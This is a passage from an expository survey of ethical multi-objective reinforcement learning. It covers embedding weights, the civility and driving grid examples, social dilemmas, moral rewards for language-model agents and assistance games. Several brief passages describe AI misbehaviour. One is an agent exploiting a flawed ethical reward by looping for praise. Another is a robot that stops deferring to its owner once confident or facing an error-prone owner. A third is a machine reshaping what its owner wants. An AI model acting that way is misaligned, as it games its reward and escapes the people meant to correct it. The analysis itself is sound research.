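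The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. It would fall from 100 to 1 if the designer gave 100 times as many points for the same ethical conduct.

*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the work by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, proves that the designer need only compare the ethically best policy with the second most ethical one, provided that both come from the list of policies that are best for some weight. Without this condition, the threshold can be too low. Suppose the three-policy example also included a policy with returns of (5.5, 3.5). It would be the second most ethical, and comparing (5, 4) with it alone would put the threshold at 1. But at that weight (8, 3) scores 11 and (5, 4) only 9. The policy (5.5, 3.5) is not best at any weight, so it isn't on the list.

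Convex Hull Value Iteration, an algorithm from 2008, produces the list. It applies the Bellman equation to sets of return vectors instead of single values and keeps only the vectors that are best for some weight. With n policies on the list, this takes roughly n log n times as long as solving the same problem with one reward.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove by elimination that a large enough weight exists. For each unethical policy, there is a weight above which it is always worse than some ethical policy. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one of these weights is the largest. Above it, only ethical policies can be optimal, and the task reward determines which of them are.

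The embedding only has to rank the right policy first; it doesn't have to rank the others correctly. It also isn't straightforward, because the designer must solve the environment before calculating the weight. It therefore doesn't contradict *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which gives Asimov's laws of robotics as a case where there is in general no straightforward way to write a single reward.

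The proof assumes a finite environment and an ethical reward that has already been written. It covers only optimal policies, so training must reach the optimum. It also assumes that at least one ethical policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues summarise this condition as "ought implies can", but it is stronger than that, because a single policy must have both the fewest violations and the most praise. Suppose a robot can save a drowning person only by knocking someone else off a bridge. The policy with the most praise then differs from the one with the fewest violations, so no policy counts as ethical and the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the robot on the sum anyway would let praise make up for violations, which the separate rewards were meant to prevent.

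By the time the designer knows the weight, the algorithm has already found the ethical-optimal policy, which the designer could simply deploy. The weight is more useful when somebody else trains the agent. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety embedding* that a designer who supplies separate rewards loses control over how the agent prioritises them, whereas an agent that receives only their sum can't ignore the ethical part.

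### The public civility game

The group's test case is a small grid on which two agents walk from adjacent cells to their destinations. A piece of garbage blocks the left agent, which can push it towards a bin or throw it at the other agent. Both agents learned in the original 2020 game, but only the left one learns in the single-agent version. It receives 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for any other step. It also receives −10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and 10 for pushing the garbage into the bin. Three policies are each best for some weight on the ethical objective.

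| Policy | Task | Violations | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Obey the norm but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The workshop version gives the discount factor as 0.7. At that rate, the three task returns correspond to arriving on the fourth, fifth and sixth move, so full civility takes the agent two extra moves. The 10 points for using the bin are discounted to 2.4 because the agent earns them only on its fifth move.

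Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight at 0.71, just above the threshold, and an agent trained with Q-learning learned to use the bin. In the workshop version, the grid has two bins and the other agent sometimes hesitates on its first move. The lower threshold rises to 0.52, but the ethical weight is still 0.7. The agent's returns settled at those of the ethical policy within 1,500 practice runs.

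With a weight of 0.71, using the bin scores 2.29 and ignoring it scores 2.27. A Q-learning agent on a tiny grid can detect that difference, but an agent that relies on rough estimates might not. A designer who expects rough estimates should choose a weight well above the minimum, at least when the near misses are worth avoiding.

### Several values in order of priority

Civility is a single value, but most people hold several and rank some above others. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the embedding to an ordered list of values. It treats the agent's own task as one of these values, called achievement. An earlier version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), does not allow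 achievement to come first.

The 2023 paper proves that in any finite environment, some set of positive weights makes the lexicographically best policy optimal. The proof starts with the two lowest-ranked values and finds a weight that gives the higher one priority. It then treats their weighted sum as a single objective and repeats the step with each higher value in turn. This version doesn't assume that an ethical policy exists. If rescuing people and not endangering them are separate values, their ranking determines which takes priority when they conflict.

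One of the paper's examples has four actions with rewards of (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). The third value matters most and the first comes next, so (4, 3, 8) is the best action. Weights of (10, 1, 100) and (3, 1, 4) both select it. Equal weights would too, but they would rank the second-best action, (1, −2, 8), last.

In the driving example, a car on a grid must reach its destination without hitting either of two pedestrians, who move partly at random, or driving over bumpy ground. Safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. The car receives 14 for arriving, −1 for any other step, and −10 for each collision or bump. Each of fourteen policies is best for some set of weights. The ethical policy has returns of 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety, while the policy that maximizes achievement alone has returns of 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and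 −7.5 for safety. With weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, a Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy.

Safety has a lower weight than comfort here, although it has the higher priority. The algorithm chooses weights by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under constraints. It fixes the weight on achievement at 1, requires the ethical policy to score higher than every other policy, and minimises the ethical policy's total score. But in this example that policy has no penalties, so it scores 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort are. All weights that meet the constraints therefore give the same total, and smaller ones might also work.

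In this example, one policy is best for both safety and comfort, so swapping their order would change nothing. Ranking achievement above comfort could change the policy, because the car might then cross bumpy ground to arrive sooner. The 2026 article reports that the ethical behaviour depends on the order of the values.

### Computing costs

To measure how adding values affects computation time, the 2023 paper uses an artificial grid environment with one dimension per value. With seven cells along each dimension, the average times on a 12-core computer were as follows.

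| Values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra value multiplies the number of states by seven, but the time grows faster, by a factor of 8, then 14, then 25. Of 64 combinations of grid size and number of values, 13 took more than ten hours, including almost all those with more than seven values. Nearly all the time is spent finding the list of policies. Choosing the ethical policy and calculating the weights took about a hundredth of a second even with seven values, so a designer who has the list can change the order of priorities with almost no extra computation.

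Real driving has far too many states for this calculation. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe an approximate method that finds the weight by training a new agent at each candidate value, a search that took 86% of the computing time in the method's original experiments. They propose instead to train one agent with the lexicographic method from the previous section, in which a multiplier rises when performance on the higher-priority objective drops. They then use the final multiplier as the weight for any later agent.

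The experiments used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with all randomness removed. The multiplier settled at about 5.7 in three training runs, and the lexicographic agents reached the goal in 98.7% of test drives. New agents trained on the weighted sum never crashed, but they drove at about 7.5 km/h and always ran out of time before reaching the goal. The safety reward adds up to 0.625 per step for staying in the middle of the right-hand lane and deducts only 0.35 for driving at 10 km/h, half the required minimum speed.

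Mayoral-Macau and colleagues still count this as a safe environment, and they plan to raise the penalty for slow driving. But the reward is only part of the problem. Judging from the reported averages, the slow cars earned roughly 0.1 points of safety reward per step, while the lexicographic cars earned roughly 0.3. The slow cars therefore hadn't found the best policy even for the reward they were given, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. With the same weight on a more complicated road, the cars reached the goal in 98% of drives but ignored the right-hand lane completely.

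### When the ethical reward is wrong

Even an exact calculation depends on the ethical reward. Suppose the agent in the civility game could tip the garbage out of the bin and push it back in, earning another 10 points each time. A policy that did this forever would collect the most praise without breaking the norm, so it would count as ethical. The procedure would then calculate a weight large enough to ensure that the agent learned this policy, and the agent would never reach its destination.

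Increasing the ethical weight doesn't help with a harm that nobody listed, because the penalty for that harm is zero at any weight. A large weight can even make a mistake in the ethical objective worse, because it removes the task's influence on the agent's choice. With a moderate weight, the agent would eventually stop playing with the bin and walk on.

### Reasons instead of rewards

Another objection is that a reward specifies how much an act counts but not why. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) argues that moral rewards also tend to commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. Dargasz instead proposes an agent that works out its duties from explicit reasons.

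The test environment has two shores joined by a narrow bridge, over which the agent must deliver a package. It can knock people off the bridge by colliding with them, and people sometimes fall in by themselves. Anyone in the water drowns unless the agent rescues them soon. The agent has rules that lead from facts to duties:

- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

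When the agent can't follow both rules, it follows the one with higher priority. Separate components carry out the duties. For example, a safety filter can block moves that would push someone off, while a neural network trained by reinforcement learning performs rescues.

The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge". If the agent walks past a drowning person, the judge's feedback is that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds this as a rule. It can learn priorities the same way. In the thesis the judge is itself a rule-based program, so the experiments test whether the agent can learn moral rules from feedback, not whether the rules are right.

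Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by ethical embedding in the bridge environment and concluded that the results support the reason-based design. Dargasz sees the design's advantage in generalisation and discusses two kinds of overfitting: learning a priority between duties that suits only a particular situation, and learning the wrong moment to switch from the delivery to a moral duty.

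A weighted sum could teach an agent the wrong priority. Suppose pushing someone aside loses the agent 10 points, a rescue gains it 20, and the discount factor is 0.7. The agent will push if doing so allows a rescue one move later, because the discounted rescue is worth 14 points, but not if the rescue comes two moves later, when it is worth only 9.8. Which goal the agent seems to put first therefore depends on its distance from the rescue, though nobody intended distance to matter morally.

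The embedding can handle this example if the designer makes rescue and not pushing separate values and ranks them. The 2023 theorem then provides weights that respect this ranking at any distance in that environment. The weights may fail on a different bridge, which the theorem does not cover, but the designer can recalculate them. Recalculation is less helpful for a delivery robot that meets a new bridge every day. A rule about people in the water applies on any bridge where the agent can recognise them, although the network that carries out the rescue may still need more training.

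The defender can also point out that the embedding starts from reasons. In the 2020 format, the norm against throwing garbage has a written condition, much like a rule in Dargasz's agent. Another agent must be adjacent and the garbage must be in front. The reason disappears only when the designer adds up the rewards. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends giving each virtue or moral value its own reward component to make the trade-offs explicit and open to audit. Logging the components helps an engineer review the agent's behaviour, but the agent still can't give the norm as its reason for acting.

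Explicit rules can also be wrong. Dargasz suggests that an agent that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, but they could find the priority that led to the push and reverse it. Dargasz also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. An agent that always puts rescue first would push someone into dangerous water for a 1% chance of saving someone else, whereas an agent that maximises expected return would take the low chance into account.

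## What changes when other agents learn too

The ethical weight for the civility game is correct only because the second agent doesn't learn. It walks to its destination no matter what the first agent does. Trading programs, delivery robots and assistants that negotiate for their owners deal with other learners, whose behaviour changes in response to theirs.

There are ethical as well as technical reasons to model these other agents. Harm, fairness and cooperation are relations between parties, so a model with only one party can't fully represent them. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, call ethics "inherently a multiagent concern". One of their examples is software that decides how loudly a phone rings. The caller, the owner and the people nearby all have an interest in that decision, and software that always puts safety before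 privacy may make the phone ring loudly for a relative's call during a meeting. They also distinguish people who make decisions within a system from people who only have a stake in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician make decisions, but the patient usually doesn't, so an arrangement that suits every decision-maker can still be bad for the patient.

Agents that each behave well can also produce a bad result together. Suppose ten farms draw water from a river, and the fish survive as long as the farms take no more than 50 units a day in total. An irrigation system that takes 10 units a day is harmless on its own, so testing it alone would reveal no problem, but ten copies take 100 units and kill the fish. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, conclude that aligning a multi-agent system is partly a problem of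 organisation, because the agents need shared norms and ways to coordinate. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, point out that even a perfectly ethical agent would have to plan for others that don't share its ethics.

### How other learners complicate training

The learning rules described so far assume that an action's average result stays the same over time. This assumption fails for the two commuters, who can share a taxi or take the train. If Y takes the taxi with probability q, X's average reward is −25 + 10q for the taxi and −20 for the train, so the taxi is better for X only when q is above one half. Suppose Y starts by taking the taxi 80% of the time and X 20% of the time. X learns that the taxi is better, at −17, while Y learns that it is worse, at −23. If both act on what they have learned, they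 swap habits, which makes both estimates out of date, and they could go on swapping indefinitely.

Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy doesn't cover it, and old experience can mislead an agent because its partner no longer behaves the same way. One common remedy is to include everyone's actions in the input to each agent's value estimates during training, so the value of "I take the taxi and Y takes the train" stays at −25 however Y's habits change. After training, each agent acts only on what it can observe. This method requires one designer to train all the agents, which is unlikely if the commuters use apps from rival companies.

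Even when learning converges, it may converge to a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses a version in which each hunter gets 5 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 4. When the partner cooperates with probability q, a hunter gets 1 + 4q on average by hunting the stag and 2 + 2q by hunting a hare. Cooperation is therefore better only when q is above one half.

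Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, although the stag is better for everyone. Tennant and colleagues' learners began by acting at random, which puts each partner's q exactly at the tipping point for a single round. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of selfish learners defected against each other in 36% of runs. The designer had not made a mistake in those runs that was absent from the others, since the rewards and the algorithm were the same. (When each agent has a reward vector, there may not even be an equilibrium to settle on.)

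A designer who controls all the agents can remove the conflict between them by giving them one shared reward. But a shared reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose one warehouse robot delivers five boxes, another delivers four, and a third delivers none and knocks one off a shelf. If the reward is boxes delivered minus boxes dropped, each robot receives 8, including the one that dropped a box. That robot could learn that standing still would raise the total to 9, but only after many runs, because the other two robots' deliveries also vary from run to run.

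A difference reward gives each robot the team's total minus what the total would have been if that robot had stood still. The three robots then receive 5, 4 and −1. The designer needs a simulator or a good model to calculate the total without that robot's action. Another method trains a separate value estimate for each agent so that the sum of the estimates predicts the team's reward. This works when the team's reward is the sum of the agents' separate contributions. If two robots earn 10 for lifting a crate together and nothing otherwise, no pair of individual scores can add up to the right total in every case.

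### The prisoner's dilemma under different rewards

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma. Each of two agents chooses whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (X's first):

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

X gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever Y does, 5 instead of 3 if Y cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Y defects. The same is true for Y, so two selfish learners both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The designer may not be able to change these payoffs but can train the agents on a different reward.

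One option is to reward each agent with the sum of both payoffs. That sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperation is then the best reply to either action, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. This result depends on the payoffs. If an agent received 7 instead of 5 for betraying a cooperator, the sum would be 7, which is more than the 6 from mutual cooperation, so an agent that maximised the sum would betray a cooperative partner.

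Another option is to leave each agent its own payoff but subtract a penalty p for defecting against a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 5 − p, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if p is above 2. Defecting against a defector still earns 1, while cooperating earns 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on what each expects of the other. An agent gains by cooperating if its partner cooperates with a probability above 1/(p − 1). If both cooperate with exactly that probability, they are also in equilibrium, but a small change by either sends them towards one of the other two. The threshold is one half with a penalty of 3 and one tenth with a penalty of 11.

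In the single-agent problems of the previous section, a large enough ethical weight guaranteed an ethical policy. Here, a larger penalty for betraying a cooperator makes cooperation easier to reach, but no such penalty can rule out mutual defection, because it doesn't apply when both agents defect. The designer could instead penalise every defection, but the agent would then cooperate even with partners who always take advantage of it.

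| Reward | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Own payoff, minus 3 for betraying a cooperator | Cooperate | Defect |
| Own payoff, minus 3 for any defection | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Selfish agents can also sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly. The strategy "tit for tat" starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Against it, defecting once gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, when tit for tat retaliates, so cooperation is the best reply if the discount factor is above two thirds. But learners don't always find this equilibrium. In Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, which had slightly different payoffs, selfish learners always ended up defecting, even though they could see the last moves and had a discount factor of 0.9.

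### Dilemmas that extend over time

In a game like this, an agent cooperates by choosing one of two actions. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that real cooperation instead extends over time and is a property of a policy. The paper introduces games in which agents must learn how to cooperate or defect. In one, two agents gather apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. The agents became more aggressive as apples became scarcer, although no action is labelled "defect".

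In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues brought inequity aversion, an idea from behavioural economics, to games of this sort. For two agents, the adjusted reward is

own reward − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far one is ahead oneself)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a betrayal earns 5 − 5β, so cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator when β is above 0.4. Being betrayed earns −5α, so defection is still the best reply to a defector. Inequity aversion therefore leads to the same two equilibria as the penalty for betrayal. Agents collect apples at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared smoothed averages of their recent rewards. Agents that disliked being ahead did more to clean a river on which everyone's apples depended, and agents that disliked being behind punished others for overharvesting.

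This approach assumes that equal rewards are fair and that agents can see one another's rewards. If one agent can pick apples twice as fast as another, equal harvests might require the faster agent to stand idle half the time. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) covers social incentives in asymmetric dilemmas like this one, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) covers cooperation between agents that can't observe others' rewards.

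### Learners with different moral rewards

Most early work gave all agents the same social preference. Tennant and colleagues instead paired learners with different moral rewards in the 2023 experiments. Besides the selfish agent, they defined five types:

- The utilitarian agent receives the sum of both payoffs.
- The deontological agent loses 5 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.
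- The equality agent receives more the closer the two payoffs are.
- The kindness agent receives 5 whenever it cooperates.
- The mixed agent receives an equally weighted sum of the equality and kindness rewards.

Only the selfish agent's reward is just its own payoff. Tennant and colleagues had each pair of agents play 10,000 rounds of one game, and repeated this 100 times. Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another. They also cooperated with the selfish agent, which exploited them in every run.

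The equality agent protected itself better, defecting against the selfish agent in every run. But it also defected against another equality agent in half the runs, because two defectors get equal payoffs. It exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate fully.

The mixed agent, which gave equality half the weight, behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent. It became more defensive only when the weight on equality was very high.

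The result for the deontological agent may be weaker evidence about its norm than it seems. The norm allows the agent to defect against a partner that has just defected, and the agent receives 0 in that case whether it cooperates or defects. Its estimates for the two actions start equal and should stay equal, so its continued cooperation with a defector may depend only on how the program breaks ties.

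*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) describes a larger experiment in which agents chose their partners. Each population had 16 members, eight of one type and one of each of eight other types. Some types had antisocial rewards, such as a bonus for every defection. An agent saw the others' most recent moves, picked a partner and played a round of the prisoner's dilemma with it.

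Cooperation reached about 70% when most agents were utilitarian or kind, but only 60% when most were deontological. The deontological agents cooperated almost all the time, but they preferred to play with antisocial agents, who exploited them. An agent that loses points only for betraying a cooperator can avoid any risk of the penalty by choosing defectors as partners. This flaw could not have appeared in the two-agent experiment, where the agents had no choice of partner. A designer could try also rewarding cooperation with cooperators, so that agents have a reason to seek them out.

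Selfish agents mostly defected in these populations. They cooperated most, nearly 40% of the time, when the majority cared about equality. Utilitarian majorities cooperated more than any other majority, but in those populations selfish agents' cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training.

### Virtuous agents in a commons

Cooperation can also fail because agents sacrifice too much. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) simulates 100 agents that must cross bridges every day to find food. On each crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent rescues it. Agents can also share food and tell each other where it is. Three numbers between −1 and 1 describe an agent's character. One of them, courage, runs from cowardice to recklessness and determines how strong a current the agent will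 enter to attempt a rescue.

The agents adjust these traits according to what they find rewarding. Stenseke compared selfish rewards, praise and blame from others, and a mixture of selfish and selfless rewards. In some runs, agents could also copy the character of a more successful agent. The averages over ten repetitions, converted to deaths per day, were as follows.

| Reward | Deaths per day | Deaths per day with copying |
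|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 12.3 | not tested |
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Selfish agents never rescued anyone or shared food. Learning from praise and blame did only slightly better than no learning, which Stenseke attributes partly to agents becoming reckless. Recklessness is so harmful because a failed rescue kills both agents. The chance of success averages one half over all currents, so attempting every rescue leads to an average of one death per fall, the same as never helping. If agents attempt only rescues that are more likely than not to succeed, the average drops to 0.75.

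All the agents in each run had the same kind of reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mixed type could survive among selfish agents. Stenseke expects selfless agents in a mixed population to suffer from freeloaders.

### Language-model agents

Moral rewards can also be used to train a language model. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt described the payoffs but called the two moves "action1" and "action2", to keep the model from relying on descriptions of the game in its pretraining data. In the main experiments, the model's opponent played tit for tat.

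The model learned to defect when its reward was its own payoff. Tennant and colleagues treat this as the expected equilibrium, but a player who looked one round ahead would cooperate, because betraying tit for tat gains 1 point and then loses 3. The model seems to have learned only from the points in each round. It learned to cooperate when its reward was the sum of payoffs, and it almost never betrayed a partner who had just cooperated when doing so carried a penalty of 3.

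A fourth model's reward was its own payoff minus the same penalty. This closely resembles the third row of the reward table above, except that the penalty depends on the opponent's previous move. The model learned not to betray cooperators, but it cooperated only about half the time across five training runs. That is roughly what one would expect from a reward that supports both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

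Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to be selfish for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward for another 500. The model unlearned some of its selfishness during training, and in later tests it played much like models trained only on the moral reward. This matters for developers who need to correct a model that already behaves badly.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the actions. The deontological model rarely betrayed a cooperator in any of them, and it mostly defected after its opponent defected. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where mutual defection gives the highest total. It had apparently learned to choose the action that maximised the total in training, rather than to maximise the total itself. When the researchers kept the original action names but swapped their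 meanings, the models' behaviour changed, which also suggests that what the models had learned was partly tied to particular words.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model generalised a moral framework. It also criticises training that rewards only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. The first criticism is especially fair for the utilitarian model, because its one habit happens to suit most of the games. The evidence is stronger for the deontological model, which responded differently to cooperators and defectors, but a rule about the opponent's last move is still far from moral judgement in ordinary life.

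*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead uses supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to imitate the calculated best choices for two utility functions in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other. One function is purely selfish. The other, from an economic theory called *homo moralis*, gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a weight above one half makes cooperation the best reply to either move. Imitation avoids trial and error, but somebody has to work out the best choices in advance, which is feasible only in simple games.

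How much a language model cooperates also depends on the game. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund. Behaviour also varied with the moral framing and with whether the agent's survival was at risk. The public goods game allows partial contributions, so some of the gap may come from how the experimenters scored cooperation. A developer still shouldn't assume a model that cooperates in one kind of dilemma will cooperate in another.

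### When cooperative agents meet selfish ones

The 2023 results raise an objection to training agents to be moral. If selfish agents exploit moral ones in every run, the owner of a moral agent loses out. A company would soon replace a negotiating program that always made concessions.

If its partner's behaviour is fixed, the utilitarian agent isn't making a mistake by its own standard when it cooperates with a defector. In that game, a cooperator and a defector get 5 points between them, and two defectors get only 4. But when the partner is learning, the agent's policy is part of the partner's training environment, and cooperating unconditionally teaches the partner that defection always earns it more points.

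A better response is to cooperate conditionally. The deontological norm permits an agent to defect against defectors, and the language model trained on it mostly did. Letting agents choose their partners also helps, as long as the reward doesn't lead them to choose the wrong ones. Tennant and colleagues suggest combining moral and selfish objectives, as in their fourth language model. Agents that cooperate conditionally can still get stuck in mutual defection, so a designer has to weigh protection from exploitation against missed cooperation.

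An agent can also take the other's learning into account directly. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2018, called learning with opponent-learning awareness. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent stood still. An opponent-aware learner instead raises

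V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

The added term accounts for the other agent's next learning step, so the opponent-aware learner can choose a policy partly for how it will affect what the other agent learns.

Suppose X cooperates with probability 0.9 after Y cooperates and 0.1 after Y defects, and γ is 0.9. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains Y at most 2 points in the current round. It also lowers X's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.8, which reduces Y's expected later payoff by at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16 points, so Y will learn to cooperate. If X ignored Y's moves, defecting would not reduce Y's later payoffs, and Y would learn to defect. This effect on Y's learning gives an opponent-aware learner, but not an ordinary one, a reason to move towards the responsive policy. Foerster and colleagues found that two opponent-aware learners arrived at tit for tat and cooperated,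 while ordinary learners defected.

The method needs a good model of how the other agent learns, and it assumes that the other agent isn't doing the same calculation. It also doesn't guarantee safety with every partner. Tennant and colleagues note that the cooperative agents in Foerster's and Hughes's experiments could be exploited by agents unlike themselves, which is a reason to test with unfamiliar partners. An agent that can steer another's learning towards cooperation might also steer it into accepting a bad deal.

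### Assistance games

The other agent may also be a human whom the machine is supposed to help. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this situation as a game that they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now better known as an assistance game. It is a Markov game with two players, a human and a machine, who receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_M, θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_M are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the machine starts with only probabilities for θ's possible values. Both players have the same reward, so there is no social dilemma, but the machine must maximise a reward it doesn't fully know, with the human's actions as its main evidence.

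Suppose an office robot is deciding whether to clear a desk. Clearing it is worth 10 if the owner wants it cleared and −10 if the papers on it are still in use, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants it cleared. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and lets the owner stop it, the average is 6, because the owner will stop it whenever the plan is bad. The robot gains from letting the owner overrule it because it is unsure what the owner wants.

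This incentive has limits. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting for permission is worth 6 − 10e, so above a 40% error rate the robot does better by ignoring the owner. And if the robot is certain what the owner wants, it gains nothing by asking. A robot that has wrongly ruled out the owner's real goal could become confident and stop deferring. The designer has to include the right goal among the possibilities and describe realistically how people make mistakes.

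The human's best behaviour changes as well. An owner who knows that the robot is watching may clear part of the desk slowly to show which papers matter, even though clearing it all at once would be quicker. The robot must then interpret these actions as teaching. Several conventions may work equally well. A neat stack could mean "finished" in one office and "leave this alone" in another, so the players again have to choose between equilibria, even though they want the same thing.

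Other researchers use games to align language models without treating the human as a player. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods in which a policy competes against other policies and people's comparisons decide which answer wins. In the basic version, the policy at the Nash equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. This is useful when a single reward can't represent people's comparisons, such as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But such a policy is trained to win comparisons, whereas the machine in an assistance game has a reason to ask questions and let someone stop it.

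Cai and colleagues also list changes in people's values and circumstances over time among the main challenges for alignment. The basic assistance game keeps θ fixed. If the machine can influence what the owner wants, it could earn a high reward by making the owner easier to please. A designer who allows θ to change must therefore decide whether the machine should serve the owner's original wishes, the new ones, or the new ones only if the owner would have accepted the change beforehand.

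## When each agent has several objectives

We could give each commuter a single payoff for each outcome of the game only because both valued a minute of travel at 0.5. Otherwise, each outcome gives each commuter a cost and a time, which they may weigh differently. If X would pay 1 to save a minute and Y only 0.2, X does best in the taxi and Y on the train, whatever the other does. They then travel separately, which was not an equilibrium when both would pay 0.5. The rewards are the same in both cases, so predicting what the agents will do also requires knowing how each agent's owner combines the objectives.

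### Shared and individual rewards and utilities

In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues sort these problems by whether all agents receive the same reward vector and by whose utility matters. The whole team may share one utility function, or each agent may have its own. Somebody outside the group, such as a government, may also combine the individual utilities into a measure of social welfare.

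| Reward vector | Utility | Example | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Players on one football team | A coverage set, as for a single agent |
| Shared | Individual | Teammates in an online game who value experience points and equipment differently | An equilibrium, stable coalitions, or a deal negotiated from a coverage set |
| Individual | Individual | The two commuters | An equilibrium or stable coalitions |
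| Shared | Social welfare | Planning roadworks to balance cost and delays | Rules and payments that make honesty pay |
| Individual | Social welfare | An auction | Rules and payments that make honesty pay |

The table has no row for individual rewards with a shared utility. Two commuters who use the same utility function still apply it to different journeys, so each has its own interests.

If a team shares both rewards and utility, a single agent could in principle control everyone. The difficulty is the number of joint actions, which is almost ten million for ten robots with five actions each.

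When agents share rewards but not utilities, they agree on which joint policies are Pareto-dominated, so they can discard those and negotiate over the rest. If they can make binding agreements, they may choose a policy that is not an equilibrium but is better for everyone. When each agent receives its own rewards, a joint policy can be Pareto optimal for one agent and dominated for another, so the options are harder to narrow down.

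Coalitions also become less stable. With a single objective, agents can always divide into groups that nobody wants to leave. The survey reports a theorem by Igarashi and Roijers that with two objectives, such a division may not exist, even if the agents' weights are almost identical.

### The (Im)balancing act

Two players who share a reward vector may have no equilibrium at all if their utility functions differ. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, prove this with a game called the (Im)balancing act. Each player chooses left, middle or right, and both receive the same pair of payoffs:

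| | Left | Middle | Right |
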